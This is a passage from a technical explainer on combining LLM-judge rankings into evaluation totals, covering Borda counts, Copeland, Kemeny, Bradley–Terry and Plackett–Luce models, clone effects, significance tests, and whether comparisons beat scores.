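Here τ is a positive number that stretches or shrinks the gaps between the documents' scores (it is not Kendall's tau), and α moves all the scores up or down. Calibration fits both numbers for each query so that the resulting scores best predict the yes-or-no answers. Since τ is positive, the order of the documents never changes.

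In the running example, a judge might assign the same confidence to B beating A on prompt 4 as to A beating B on prompt 1. The uncalibrated gaps would then be equal, although the true gaps are 3 points on prompt 4 and 30 on prompt 1. But A and B would probably pass the same criteria on prompt 4 and different ones on prompt 1, so calibration would shrink the gap on prompt 4 and keep the gap on prompt 1. In the real data, τ varied about threefold between queries.

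Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against grades from 46 human annotators. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The annotators answered questions similar to the judge's criteria, which probably helped. The criteria alone distinguished search systems about as well as the full method did, but they left many documents tied. When the two methods produced different top tens, other judge models mostly picked the full method's.

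## Turning rank positions into totals

In the running example, a perfect judge ranks the systems A, B, C, D for prompts 1 to 3 and B, C, D, A for prompts 4 and 5. To find the best system overall, an evaluator has to combine these five rankings, and the usual methods don't all give the same winner.

### Borda points

A candidate earns one Borda point for each candidate ranked below it, so rank *r* in a list of *n* earns *n* − *r* points. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in 18th-century France.

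| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on each of prompts 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points on each of prompts 4–5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total points** | **9** | **12** | **7** | **2** |
| Average rank | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| In-list win rate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

B wins, although A came first on three of the five prompts. A got no points at all on the other two.

Counting each system's pairwise wins over the five prompts gives the same totals.

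| | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Beat D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 5 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

According to *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007), Borda points are essentially the only points scale whose totals can be calculated from the table of wins alone when every list is complete. With a scale such as 5, 3, 1, 0, the totals have to be calculated from the positions.

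A candidate's average points are *n* minus its average rank, so sorting by average rank gives the same order as sorting by Borda points. B's average rank of 1.6 gives it 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 points per prompt, or 12 points over five prompts. Khan reported average ranks in which higher numbers were better, and these were average Borda points plus 1.

Dividing the points by *n* − 1, the number of rivals in the list, gives the in-list win rate. B faced three rivals on each of five prompts and won 12 of the 15 comparisons, or 80%.

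### Ties, incomplete lists and lists of different lengths

Tied candidates split the points for the places they occupy equally. If a judge puts A first on prompt 1, ties B and C, and puts D last, then B and C split the 2 points for second place and the 1 point for third, getting 1.5 each. This is the same as giving each of them one point for beating D and half a point for the tie.

Ties can change the winner. The pointwise judge that rounded its scores to whole numbers tied B with C on prompts 1 to 3, and tied all four systems on prompts 4 and 5. Converting those scores to Borda points gives A 12, B 7.5, C 7.5 and D 3. A now wins because it no longer comes last on the two prompts where the answers were nearly equal.

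An incomplete ranking needs a different rule. Suppose a judge ranks only its top two on prompt 4, B first and C second. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) describes three ways to score such a ballot.

| Method | B | C | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The untreated count scores both missing candidates as if they had come last. The modified count assigns points upwards from the bottom of the short list, so a judge that ranks fewer candidates has less influence. The averaged count splits the leftover points equally between the missing candidates, A and D, which treats them as tied for third. The paper argues for the averaged count because it gives every voter equal influence. This count also suits a judge that was only asked for a top two, since it did not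 rank the rest.

All three methods assume that the judge saw the missing candidates. If system D crashed and never answered prompt 4, the judge ranked a complete list of three, and D should get neither points nor losses for that prompt.

Raw Borda points from lists of different lengths aren't comparable, because third place is worth 1 point in a list of four and 7 points in a list of ten. Dividing the points by the number of other outputs in the list gives win rates of 1/3 and 7/9. These rates are fairer to compare, but they ignore how strong the other outputs were.

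There are also two ways to average win rates. Suppose a system comes first in a list of three and fifth in a list of ten, so it beats 2 of 2 rivals in one list and 5 of 9 in the other. Averaging the two win rates gives 0.78, while pooling the comparisons gives 7 wins out of 11, or 0.64. The first method weights each list equally, and the second weights each comparison equally. If each list is a different prompt, weighting lists equally usually makes more sense, because a prompt doesn't become more important when more systems answer it.

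### Other rules on the same lists

The simplest alternative to Borda is to count only first places, and A wins the running example this way by three to two. The Dowdall scale is a compromise that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) points out that first place matters more on this scale than on Borda's, and that candidates that are never outstanding do less well. A and B tie on the Dowdall scale in the running example.

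| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dowdall points | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Borda points | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Copeland (head-to-head victories) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Copeland's rule compares each pair of candidates and gives one victory to whichever wins on more prompts. A beats each of the others on three prompts out of five, so it has three victories and is the Condorcet winner. B beats C and D on every prompt, but Copeland's rule counts a 5–0 result the same as a 3–2 result. B overtakes A under Borda because a candidate earns more points for a 5–0 result.

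Kemeny's rule picks the order that disagrees least with the judge's lists, counting one disagreement for every pair that a list puts the other way round. The order A, B, C, D has no disagreements with the first three lists and three with each of the last two, or six in total. The Borda order, B, A, C, D, has seven, and every other order has at least eight, so A wins again, but only by one disagreement. Checking every order is easy with four candidates because there are only 24 possible orders, but with 20 candidates there are more than two quintillion.

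A few rules use Borda points and still always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Nanson's method, which removes every candidate below the average total, recomputes the points and repeats. The average in the example is 7.5, so C and D drop out, and A then beats B by three prompts to two.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules on real rankings. Each of six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked all six models' answers, including its own. Gao and colleagues merged the six rankings for each question and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. These are the average correlations on a set of general questions.

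| | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |

Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny's rule, which had the highest figures of the three, but the differences between the rules are small compared with the variation between questions (a standard deviation of 0.33 or more). Borda scored higher than Copeland on one measure and lower on the other. The leaderboard is also a crude reference for single questions because its order is the same for all of them, so a judge that correctly ranks a weak model's good answer highly gets a lower correlation.

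### Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce

Statisticians often prefer to fit a model of how the results came about. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each candidate a strength *s* and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate with twice its rival's strength wins two times out of three. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the many arguments that lead to this model.

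Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals from pairwise verdicts, does this by starting with equal strengths and repeatedly applying

new s_i = w_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

Here *w_i* is candidate *i*'s total wins, with a tie counting as half a win, and *n_ij* is the number of times *i* met *j*. After each round, the strengths are rescaled to add up to 1.

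In the running example, every pair met five times and all four strengths start at 0.25. The denominator is then 30 for each, so the first round divides the Borda totals by 30. Later rounds spread the strengths out but don't change their order.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Final Bradley–Terry strengths | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The Bradley–Terry formula uses each candidate's total wins, but not which rivals it beat. Once the strengths converge, each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every pair has met equally often, a candidate with more wins must have a higher strength, so Bradley–Terry puts the candidates in Borda order. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this and warns that it may fail if some pairs meet more often than others. In that case Bradley–Terry has an advantage because,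 unlike raw Borda totals, it accounts for the strength of each candidate's opponents.

The fitted model describes the example poorly because it assigns each system a single strength, while A's position depends on the prompt. It gives B a 69% chance of beating A, although A won three of their five meetings.

Bradley–Terry also fails if a candidate never loses. After prompts 1 to 3 alone, A is undefeated, so its best-fitting strength is infinite. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the general condition for finite strengths: however the candidates are split into two groups, at least one candidate in each group must have beaten someone in the other. The usual fix is to penalize extreme strengths, which Borda points don't require.

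The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to whole lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best candidate, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a candidate's chance of being picked is its share of the remaining strength:

P(A, B, C, D) = s_A/(s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D) × s_B/(s_B + s_C + s_D) × s_C/(s_C + s_D)

With only two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With four, it can give a different order from Borda points. Plackett–Luce, fitted to the five lists, gives B a strength of 0.58, C 0.20, A 0.16 and D 0.06. C overtakes A, although A beat C on three of the five prompts and has more Borda points. This happens because the judge picked D over A on prompts 4 and 5, when only those two remained. D is the weakest system, so losing to it at that stage counts heavily against A, even though A was only one point behind.

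### Borda counting inside preference learning

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual training method fits a Bradley–Terry model to those choices. People disagree, though, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method combines their differing judgments by Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. If *r* is the learned reward, then for any two answers *a* and *b*:

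r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but isn't visible to the reward model, such as who is choosing. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and may mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth +20 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 per user on average, but the learned reward favours leaving it out because 80% of users would rather not see it.

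The Borda order matches the order of average value if people's disagreements are random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Otherwise it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from choices alone, because choices don't contain enough information about how much each person cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested a real case of hidden context, using a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. Their alternative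 method estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer and scores the answer by the bottom of that range, so an answer that raters disagree about gets a low score. One version reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, traces the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo, who had the key equation before Bradley and Terry. It also explains that Borda counting tends to reward an answer that most people find acceptable against most alternatives, even if another answer has more supporters in a direct contest. Critics object that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones. In the running example, B is that sort of candidate because it never finishes below second.

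According to the survey, developers often reduce several people's votes on a pair to a single majority label before they fit the model. This discards the margins, so the result is Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. If the five prompts were five voters, this step alone would change the winner from B to A. Real reward models also can't set every reward independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model, unlike Borda counting, can then rank one answer above another that every annotator preferred.

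### One evaluation from prompt to total

Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, used Borda points to compare a small model trained to give personal finance advice with seven other models on 504 questions from Reddit. Some of the other models were three or four times its size.

The judges were DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. Each saw all eight answers to a question at once, without the names of the models that wrote them, and ranked them separately for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. Each prompt defined one criterion, listed what to reward and what to penalise, and told the judge to ignore everything else, so a judge ranking for accuracy was not supposed to mark an answer down for its style. DeepSeek-V3 ranked each set of answers in five different shuffles and Kimi-K2 in three, which makes 12,096 ranked lists over three criteria and 504 questions.

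Theerthala averaged each answer's Borda points over each judge's shuffles, then over the two judges, and finally over the questions. Averaging within each judge first gives the judges equal weight, even though they ranked different numbers of shuffles. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gives an answer 6, 5, 6, 4 and 6 points, and Kimi-K2 gives it 3, 4 and 2. The judges' averages are 5.4 and 3.0, so the answer scores 4.2. Averaging all eight numbers at once would give 4.5, because five of them come from DeepSeek-V3.

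The new model came fourth of eight overall, behind three larger ones, and did worst on accuracy. The two judges' rankings of the same answers had an average Kendall's tau of 0.64, so they ordered about 82% of pairs the same way, or 23 of the 28 in each list. They agreed most on relevance, with a tau of 0.69.

Theerthala calls this substantial agreement, and it is reasonable for single questions. Judges agree much more closely on averages over many questions. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four judges score 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian exams for would-be magistrates. When they ranked the models by each judge's average scores, the mean tau between judges was 0.913. Averaging removes much of the noise, and the 23 models also differed widely in ability, so the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the judges.

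Theerthala left out judges from the Gemini and Qwen families because models from those families had helped create the data or formed the basis of the new model. But one of the eight competitors was a DeepSeek model, so the judge DeepSeek-V3 may have favoured it. No people ranked the answers, and Pires and colleagues note about their own results that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong.

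### Averaging over several judges

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different the mistakes are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and put the average, φ, into a standard formula from survey statistics:

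effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of *k* judges is worth *k* independent judges if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but only one if they all make the same errors (φ = 1). The average φ here was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

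A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, because the three most similar pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

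Later results mostly agree on the size of the effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests the best judge equalled or beat the panel, but identifying the best judge requires the correct answers, so a panel can still be the safer choice.

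Most of this evidence comes from judges choosing labels or picking the better of two answers, and the correlation may differ when they rank long answers. The same formula applies to averages of Borda points if the judges are equally noisy. With a correlation of 0.391, two judges like Theerthala's would count as about 1.4 independent judges.

Another option is to weight the judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) extends Bradley–Terry with a reliability value for each judge, which it learns from the comparisons without human labels. This can reduce the influence of an erratic judge, but it is less likely to help with a mistake that most of the judges share, because it can't be detected from their verdicts. Kohli tried two methods, one that weights judges by accuracy and one that estimates each judge's error rates, and neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

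Correlated judges also make results look more certain than they are. For *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models judge each other's advice on personal conflicts. They measured the share of model pairs whose scores had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. It was 73.7% when they reduced the 20 verdicts on each comparison to a majority vote, and 90.5% when they kept every verdict as a separate result. Some of that increase is probably false precision, because 20 judges reading the same two answers don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating them as independent can change which differences count as statistically significant. It is safer to average the judges' points on each prompt, then estimate the uncertainty from how much those averages vary between prompts.

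## What Borda totals discard, and what they depend on

In the running example, system B beats A by 12 Borda points to 9, but A's answers have an average true quality of 83.4 and B's average 67.2. Choosing B for its Borda total would lose about 16 points of quality per prompt on average. The judge put every list in the true order, but the totals are still misleading because they ignore how far apart the answers are in quality and depend on which other systems are in the pool.

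### Margins and level

On prompt 1, A's answer is 30 points better than B's, and A gets one more Borda point than B. On prompt 4, A's answer is only three points worse, but A gets three fewer Borda points because C and D rank between them, so this small loss changes the difference between A's and B's Borda totals three times as much as the 30-point win.

Combining the ranks differently wouldn't solve this, because no rule that uses only the lists can determine which system has the higher average. Suppose A's answers to prompts 1 to 3 had qualities of 61, 63 and 62. A would still come first on all three, by one point each time, and the judge would return the same five lists. But A's average would now be 66.6, slightly below B's. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules pick A in both cases, which is right in the original example and wrong in this one.

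A perfectly reliable judge gives the same ranking every time, so repeating the calls doesn't show the margins between outputs either. Repeated calls to a less reliable judge would show more about the margins, because it would reverse close pairs more often than distant ones.

The totals also don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. If all 20 answers were 30 points worse, D's answer to prompt 3 would be worth only 20, but every list and every total would stay the same. Only an anchor in the lists could reveal the drop.

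### How the other systems affect the result

These are the Borda totals for the same five prompts as the pool grows.

| Pool | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | | |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 | 2 | |
| All four | 9 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although the judge still ranks A above B on three of five prompts and never ranks C first.

The gap in Borda points between two systems on one prompt is 1 plus the number of systems ranked between them. A leads B by 1 point on each of prompts 1 to 3 and trails by 3 on each of prompts 4 and 5, so it finishes 3 points behind overall (3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3). A system ranked below both A and B adds a point to each, and one ranked above both adds nothing, so only systems ranked between them on some prompts can change the gap. Bradley–Terry strengths have the same weakness of depending on the other systems, because they give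 the same order as Borda totals when every pair has been compared equally often.

Borda points therefore violate the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the overall order of two candidates should depend only on how the individual rankings order those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this principle is very hard to satisfy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of his result. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can simultaneously handle every possible set of rankings, always return a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter the final say, and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

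In the running example, each prompt counts as a voter. Deciding every pair by majority satisfies independence, since the count for A against B doesn't depend on C. But it doesn't always produce an order. If three prompts give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but the rankings in a particular evaluation may be easier to combine. Suppose the systems differ mainly in how long their answers are, each prompt has an ideal length, and the judge likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Then, with an odd number of prompts and no ties, majorities always produce a consistent order. The running example fits this pattern if A writes the shortest answers and D the longest. The majority order is A, B, C, D, and removing any system leaves the order of the others unchanged.

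### Near-copies of a system

Developers can easily exploit Borda's dependence on the pool because they often have several versions of one system. Voting theorists call candidates *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. B, C and D are clones in all five lists, although the scores for their answers to prompt 3 differ by up to 11 points. B finishes ahead of A because it has two clones that it always beats.

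A's developer could respond by entering two slightly worse versions of A that always rank directly below it. The first would tie A with B at 14 points each, and the second would put A ahead, 19 to 16.

The number of clones needed depends on how far behind a system starts. Suppose the pool contains only A and B, and A wins on a share *p* of the prompts. A then leads by 2*p* − 1 points per prompt. Each clone that always ranks just below B gives B one more point per prompt and gives A only *p* more, so it cuts A's lead by 1 − *p*. B overtakes A once

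number of clones > (2p − 1) / (1 − p)

If A wins 60% of the prompts, one clone is enough. If A wins 90%, B needs nine.

This works only if the clones are reliably worse than the original. A clone exactly as good as B would lose to B only half the time, giving B half a point per prompt. A would gain 0.6 points per prompt from the same clone, so adding it would help A more than B. Counting only first places creates the opposite incentive, because a clone takes first places away from the original. If a clone of A narrowly beat A on prompt 1, A would have two first places instead of three and would tie with B.

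### Testing for changes in the judge

In the table above, the judge's verdicts on A and B never change. A real judge might also judge A and B differently when C is included, for instance if C's answer reveals that A's omits a fact. The two effects look the same in the totals, but an evaluator can test for them separately.

To test for the arithmetic effect, the evaluator deletes a system from the lists the judge has already returned and recomputes the totals, which requires no new judge calls. Deleting one system at a time isn't always enough. In the running example, B still leads by 7 to 6 after either C or D is deleted, and A wins only when both are. It is safer to also check the head-to-head count for every close pair.

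Testing whether C changes how the judge ranks A against B requires new calls. The judge ranks A and B without C, then ranks all three, and the evaluator compares how often B finishes ahead of A. Position bias could distort this comparison, so the answers should appear in every possible order equally often (two orders for two answers, six for three). Suppose that on prompt 4 the judge puts B above A in 22 of 24 calls without C, but in 14 of 24 with C. If the calls are independent and C has no effect, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. The evaluator can then replace C with another answer of similar length to see whether the change came from C's content or would occur with any third answer.

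Pointwise scores avoid both problems, because each answer has its own call and each system its own average.

### Significance tests on average ranks

The pool also affects the tests that researchers use to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. A common procedure starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether the systems' average ranks differ at all. If they do, the mean-ranks test compares the systems in pairs. For a pool of *m* systems ranked on *n* prompts, it calculates

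z = |average rank of A − average rank of B| / √(m(m + 1) / (6n))

For a single comparison at the usual 5% level, a *z* above 1.96 is significant.

The difference in average rank is the same as the difference in average Borda points, so the other systems in the pool affect both in the same way. If 200 prompts have the same mix of orders as the running example, A beats B on 120 and loses on 80. With only A and B in the pool, A is significantly better (*z* = 2.8). Adding C and D makes B significantly better (*z* = 4.6), even though the judge's verdicts on A and B haven't changed.

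In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) describe a similar case with five algorithms and 20 datasets. Algorithm A is 80% accurate and B 50% on half of the datasets, and their accuracies are swapped on the other half. When only A and B are compared, they are evenly matched and the tests return a p-value of 1. But D and E always beat A, while they beat B only on the datasets where B does badly. Once C, D and E are added, B ranks significantly better than A under the mean-ranks test. Benavoli and colleagues warn that testing a new algorithm alongside weaker variants of it can inflate its lead over an older rival, which is another instance of the clone problem.

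The other systems in a pool can also hide a real difference between two systems. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was better than A by one and a half standard deviations, and three other algorithms were much better than both. Counting wins between A and B detected the difference 94% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the mean-ranks test. The three strong algorithms ranked above both A and B, so they barely affected the gap between A's and B's mean ranks. But the test's formula assumes that this gap has five times as much variance in a pool of five as in a pool of two, so the gap must be much bigger to count as significant.

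The problem also occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on 54 datasets, each time adding two of five other classifiers to the pool. The difference between the original two was significant in seven of the ten possible pools.

They recommend tests that use only the two systems being compared. The *sign test* counts how often each one wins. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences between them by size and gives larger differences more weight. This usually makes it more powerful, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically. For the two real classifiers, it gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of what else was in the pool. Either test still needs a correction when researchers compare many pairs, so the result depends slightly on how many other systems there are, but not on how well they perform.

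The sign test is the natural choice for listwise rankings, because a list doesn't give the size of the difference between two answers, and the difference in their ranks depends on how many other systems' answers fall between them. The test shows which system wins more often, but without the sizes of the differences it can't show which is better on average.

### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

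So far the example has put rankings at a disadvantage by comparing them with true qualities, which no judge can report exactly. If real scores are noisy enough, rankings might still be the better choice.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and the others saw items in pairs and chose the larger. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The times are medians for the whole task.

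| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
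| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Relevance and taglines have no correct answers, so for those tasks the table shows how often participants disagreed with each other.

Comparing was faster and more accurate on every task, though sometimes only slightly. This suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each and picking the higher score. If they did, their scores should contain at least as much information as their comparisons, because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison.

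A single comparison still provides at most one bit, so Shah and colleagues worked out when its lower noise makes up for this. In their model, a score is an item's true quality plus random noise of size σ_score. A comparison takes the true difference between two items, adds noise of size σ_pair, and reports only which item came out ahead. With *d* items and a large number *n* of judgments spread evenly, the best possible method has these worst-case squared errors per item:

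scores: d·σ_score² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008·κ·d·σ_pair² / n and (5/κ²)·d·σ_pair² / n

κ is defined for two items with the widest gap in quality that the model allows. It is the probability that a comparison orders them correctly multiplied by the probability that it orders them incorrectly, so it is at most 1/4.

Both errors grow with *d*/*n*, so the number of items and judgments doesn't affect which method is better. Comparisons are certain to have the smaller error if σ_score² is greater than 5σ_pair²/κ², and scores are certain to have it if σ_score² is less than 0.0008κσ_pair². Between these limits, the theorem doesn't determine which method is better. The upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one, so the result is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a method. When comparisons almost never go wrong, κ is close to zero and the upper limit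 becomes very large, which reflects the earlier point that comparisons from a perfectly reliable judge carry no information about margins.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues extended the analysis to choosing the best of several items. For small sets, the errors still grow the same way with the number of items, and only the constants change. The result doesn't cover complete rankings.

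In the 2014 study, Shah and colleagues also used answers from five people at a time to estimate the actual values for three of the tasks. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330), reduced it somewhat for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and made little difference for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). However, the study first rescaled both sets of estimates so that the largest value was 1 and the smallest was −1, so these errors don't reflect the fact that comparisons lose the overall level of the values.

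Much of this may not apply to judge models. People saved time by comparing, but a judge model's cost depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes, and comparing every pair means reading each answer several times. The theory also assumes that errors are independent, whereas a judge model may repeat the same mistake in every call. The practical advice still applies, which is to test both methods on a few items with known answers and measure how noisy each one is before choosing. This is easy to do with a judge model and a small set of human ratings.

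### What badly calibrated scores can still reveal

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proved that reviewers' scores carry information beyond their order, even if the reviewers' scales are as misleading as possible. People often discard the scores because one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4, so only the order seems to mean anything.

Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item chosen at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so rankings are useless, and a guess at which is better is right half the time. Suppose the items are two answers, A and B, and A is better. A strict judge would score A at 5 and B at 2, and a lenient one would score A at 10 and B at 7.

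| Assignment | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge scores A, lenient judge scores B | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Lenient judge scores A, strict judge scores B | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Picking the higher score is right in one assignment and wrong in the other, which is no better than guessing. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. A's leads in the two assignments, −2 and 8, add up to 6, which is also the strict judge's preference for A (5 − 2) plus the lenient judge's (10 − 7). Both judges prefer the better answer, so this sum is always positive. If one assignment gives a misleading gap, the other must therefore give a larger gap in the right direction.

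Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap *g*:

P(pick the higher score) = (1 + w(g)) / 2, for example with w(g) = g / (1 + g)

In the first assignment, the gap is 2, so the method picks B with probability 5/6 and is right only 1/6 of the time. In the second, the gap is 8, so it correctly picks A with probability 17/18. On average, it is right 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

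The method has to be random because, as Wang and Shah proved, any fixed rule does no better than guessing for some pair of scales. Averaging scores from many reviewers doesn't solve this if each reviewer scores only one of the two items. Wang and Shah also applied their method to longer rankings, where each reviewer scores a pair of items. If every true order is equally likely in advance, the method recovers the complete order more often than any method that uses only the rankings.

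The gain over rankings can be tiny, though, and the method does badly when the scores are already reliable. If two accurate judges gave A 9 and B 6, A would clearly be the right choice, but the formula would still pick B one time in eight. In one simulation, the method was right about 54.5% of the time when one reviewer was heavily biased. When neither was, it was right about 62.5% of the time, while picking the higher score would have been right every time. Few evaluators would want a leaderboard that depends on chance, so the result is more valuable as proof that badly calibrated scores contain information that rankings don't.

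The proof relies on three premises, which hold to different degrees for judge models. The first is that answers are assigned to judges at random, which an evaluator can easily arrange. The second is that each judge gives a better answer a strictly higher score, but many judge models give the same score, such as 8, to answers of different quality. The third is that a judge's scores agree with its rankings. Wang and Shah had careful human reviewers in mind and acknowledge that this premise may fail when people rush. The *TrustJudge* experiments found that it often fails for judge models too.

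### The case for Borda points

Ranks limit the effect of one extreme score. If a judge misread A's answer to prompt 1 and gave it 0 instead of 90, A's average would fall from 83.4 to 65.4, below B's. In a ranking, the same mistake would put A last on that prompt, and A would lose three points whether the judge thought its answer slightly worse than the others or worthless.

Ranks also give every prompt the same range of points. A's high average depends on counting a 30-point lead on prompt 1 ten times as much as a three-point lead on prompt 4. That is right if the scores measure true quality, but a judge might use more of the scale for factual questions than for poems, and the factual questions would then dominate the average for that reason alone. Arrow similarly refused to add up different people's preferences, arguing that they have no common unit. The objection is weaker when one judge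 model applies the same criteria throughout, but ten points may still represent a different amount of quality on a poem than on a proof.

One compromise is to rescale the scores on each prompt so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the running example, A then wins by 3.00 to 2.77. This keeps the relative margins within each prompt and removes differences in scale between prompts. But the result still depends on which answers are in the pool, because the best and worst answers set the scale.

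Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a voting rule should sometimes take other candidates into account when choosing between two. Suppose 45 voters rank three candidates in the order X, Z, Y and 55 rank them Y, X, Z. X wins with 145 Borda points to Y's 110. If the 45 voters then move Z to the bottom, Y wins by 155 to 145, although no voter has switched the order of X and Y. Maskin considers this reasonable because voters probably see a larger gap between X and Y when they put Z between them than when they rank Z below both.

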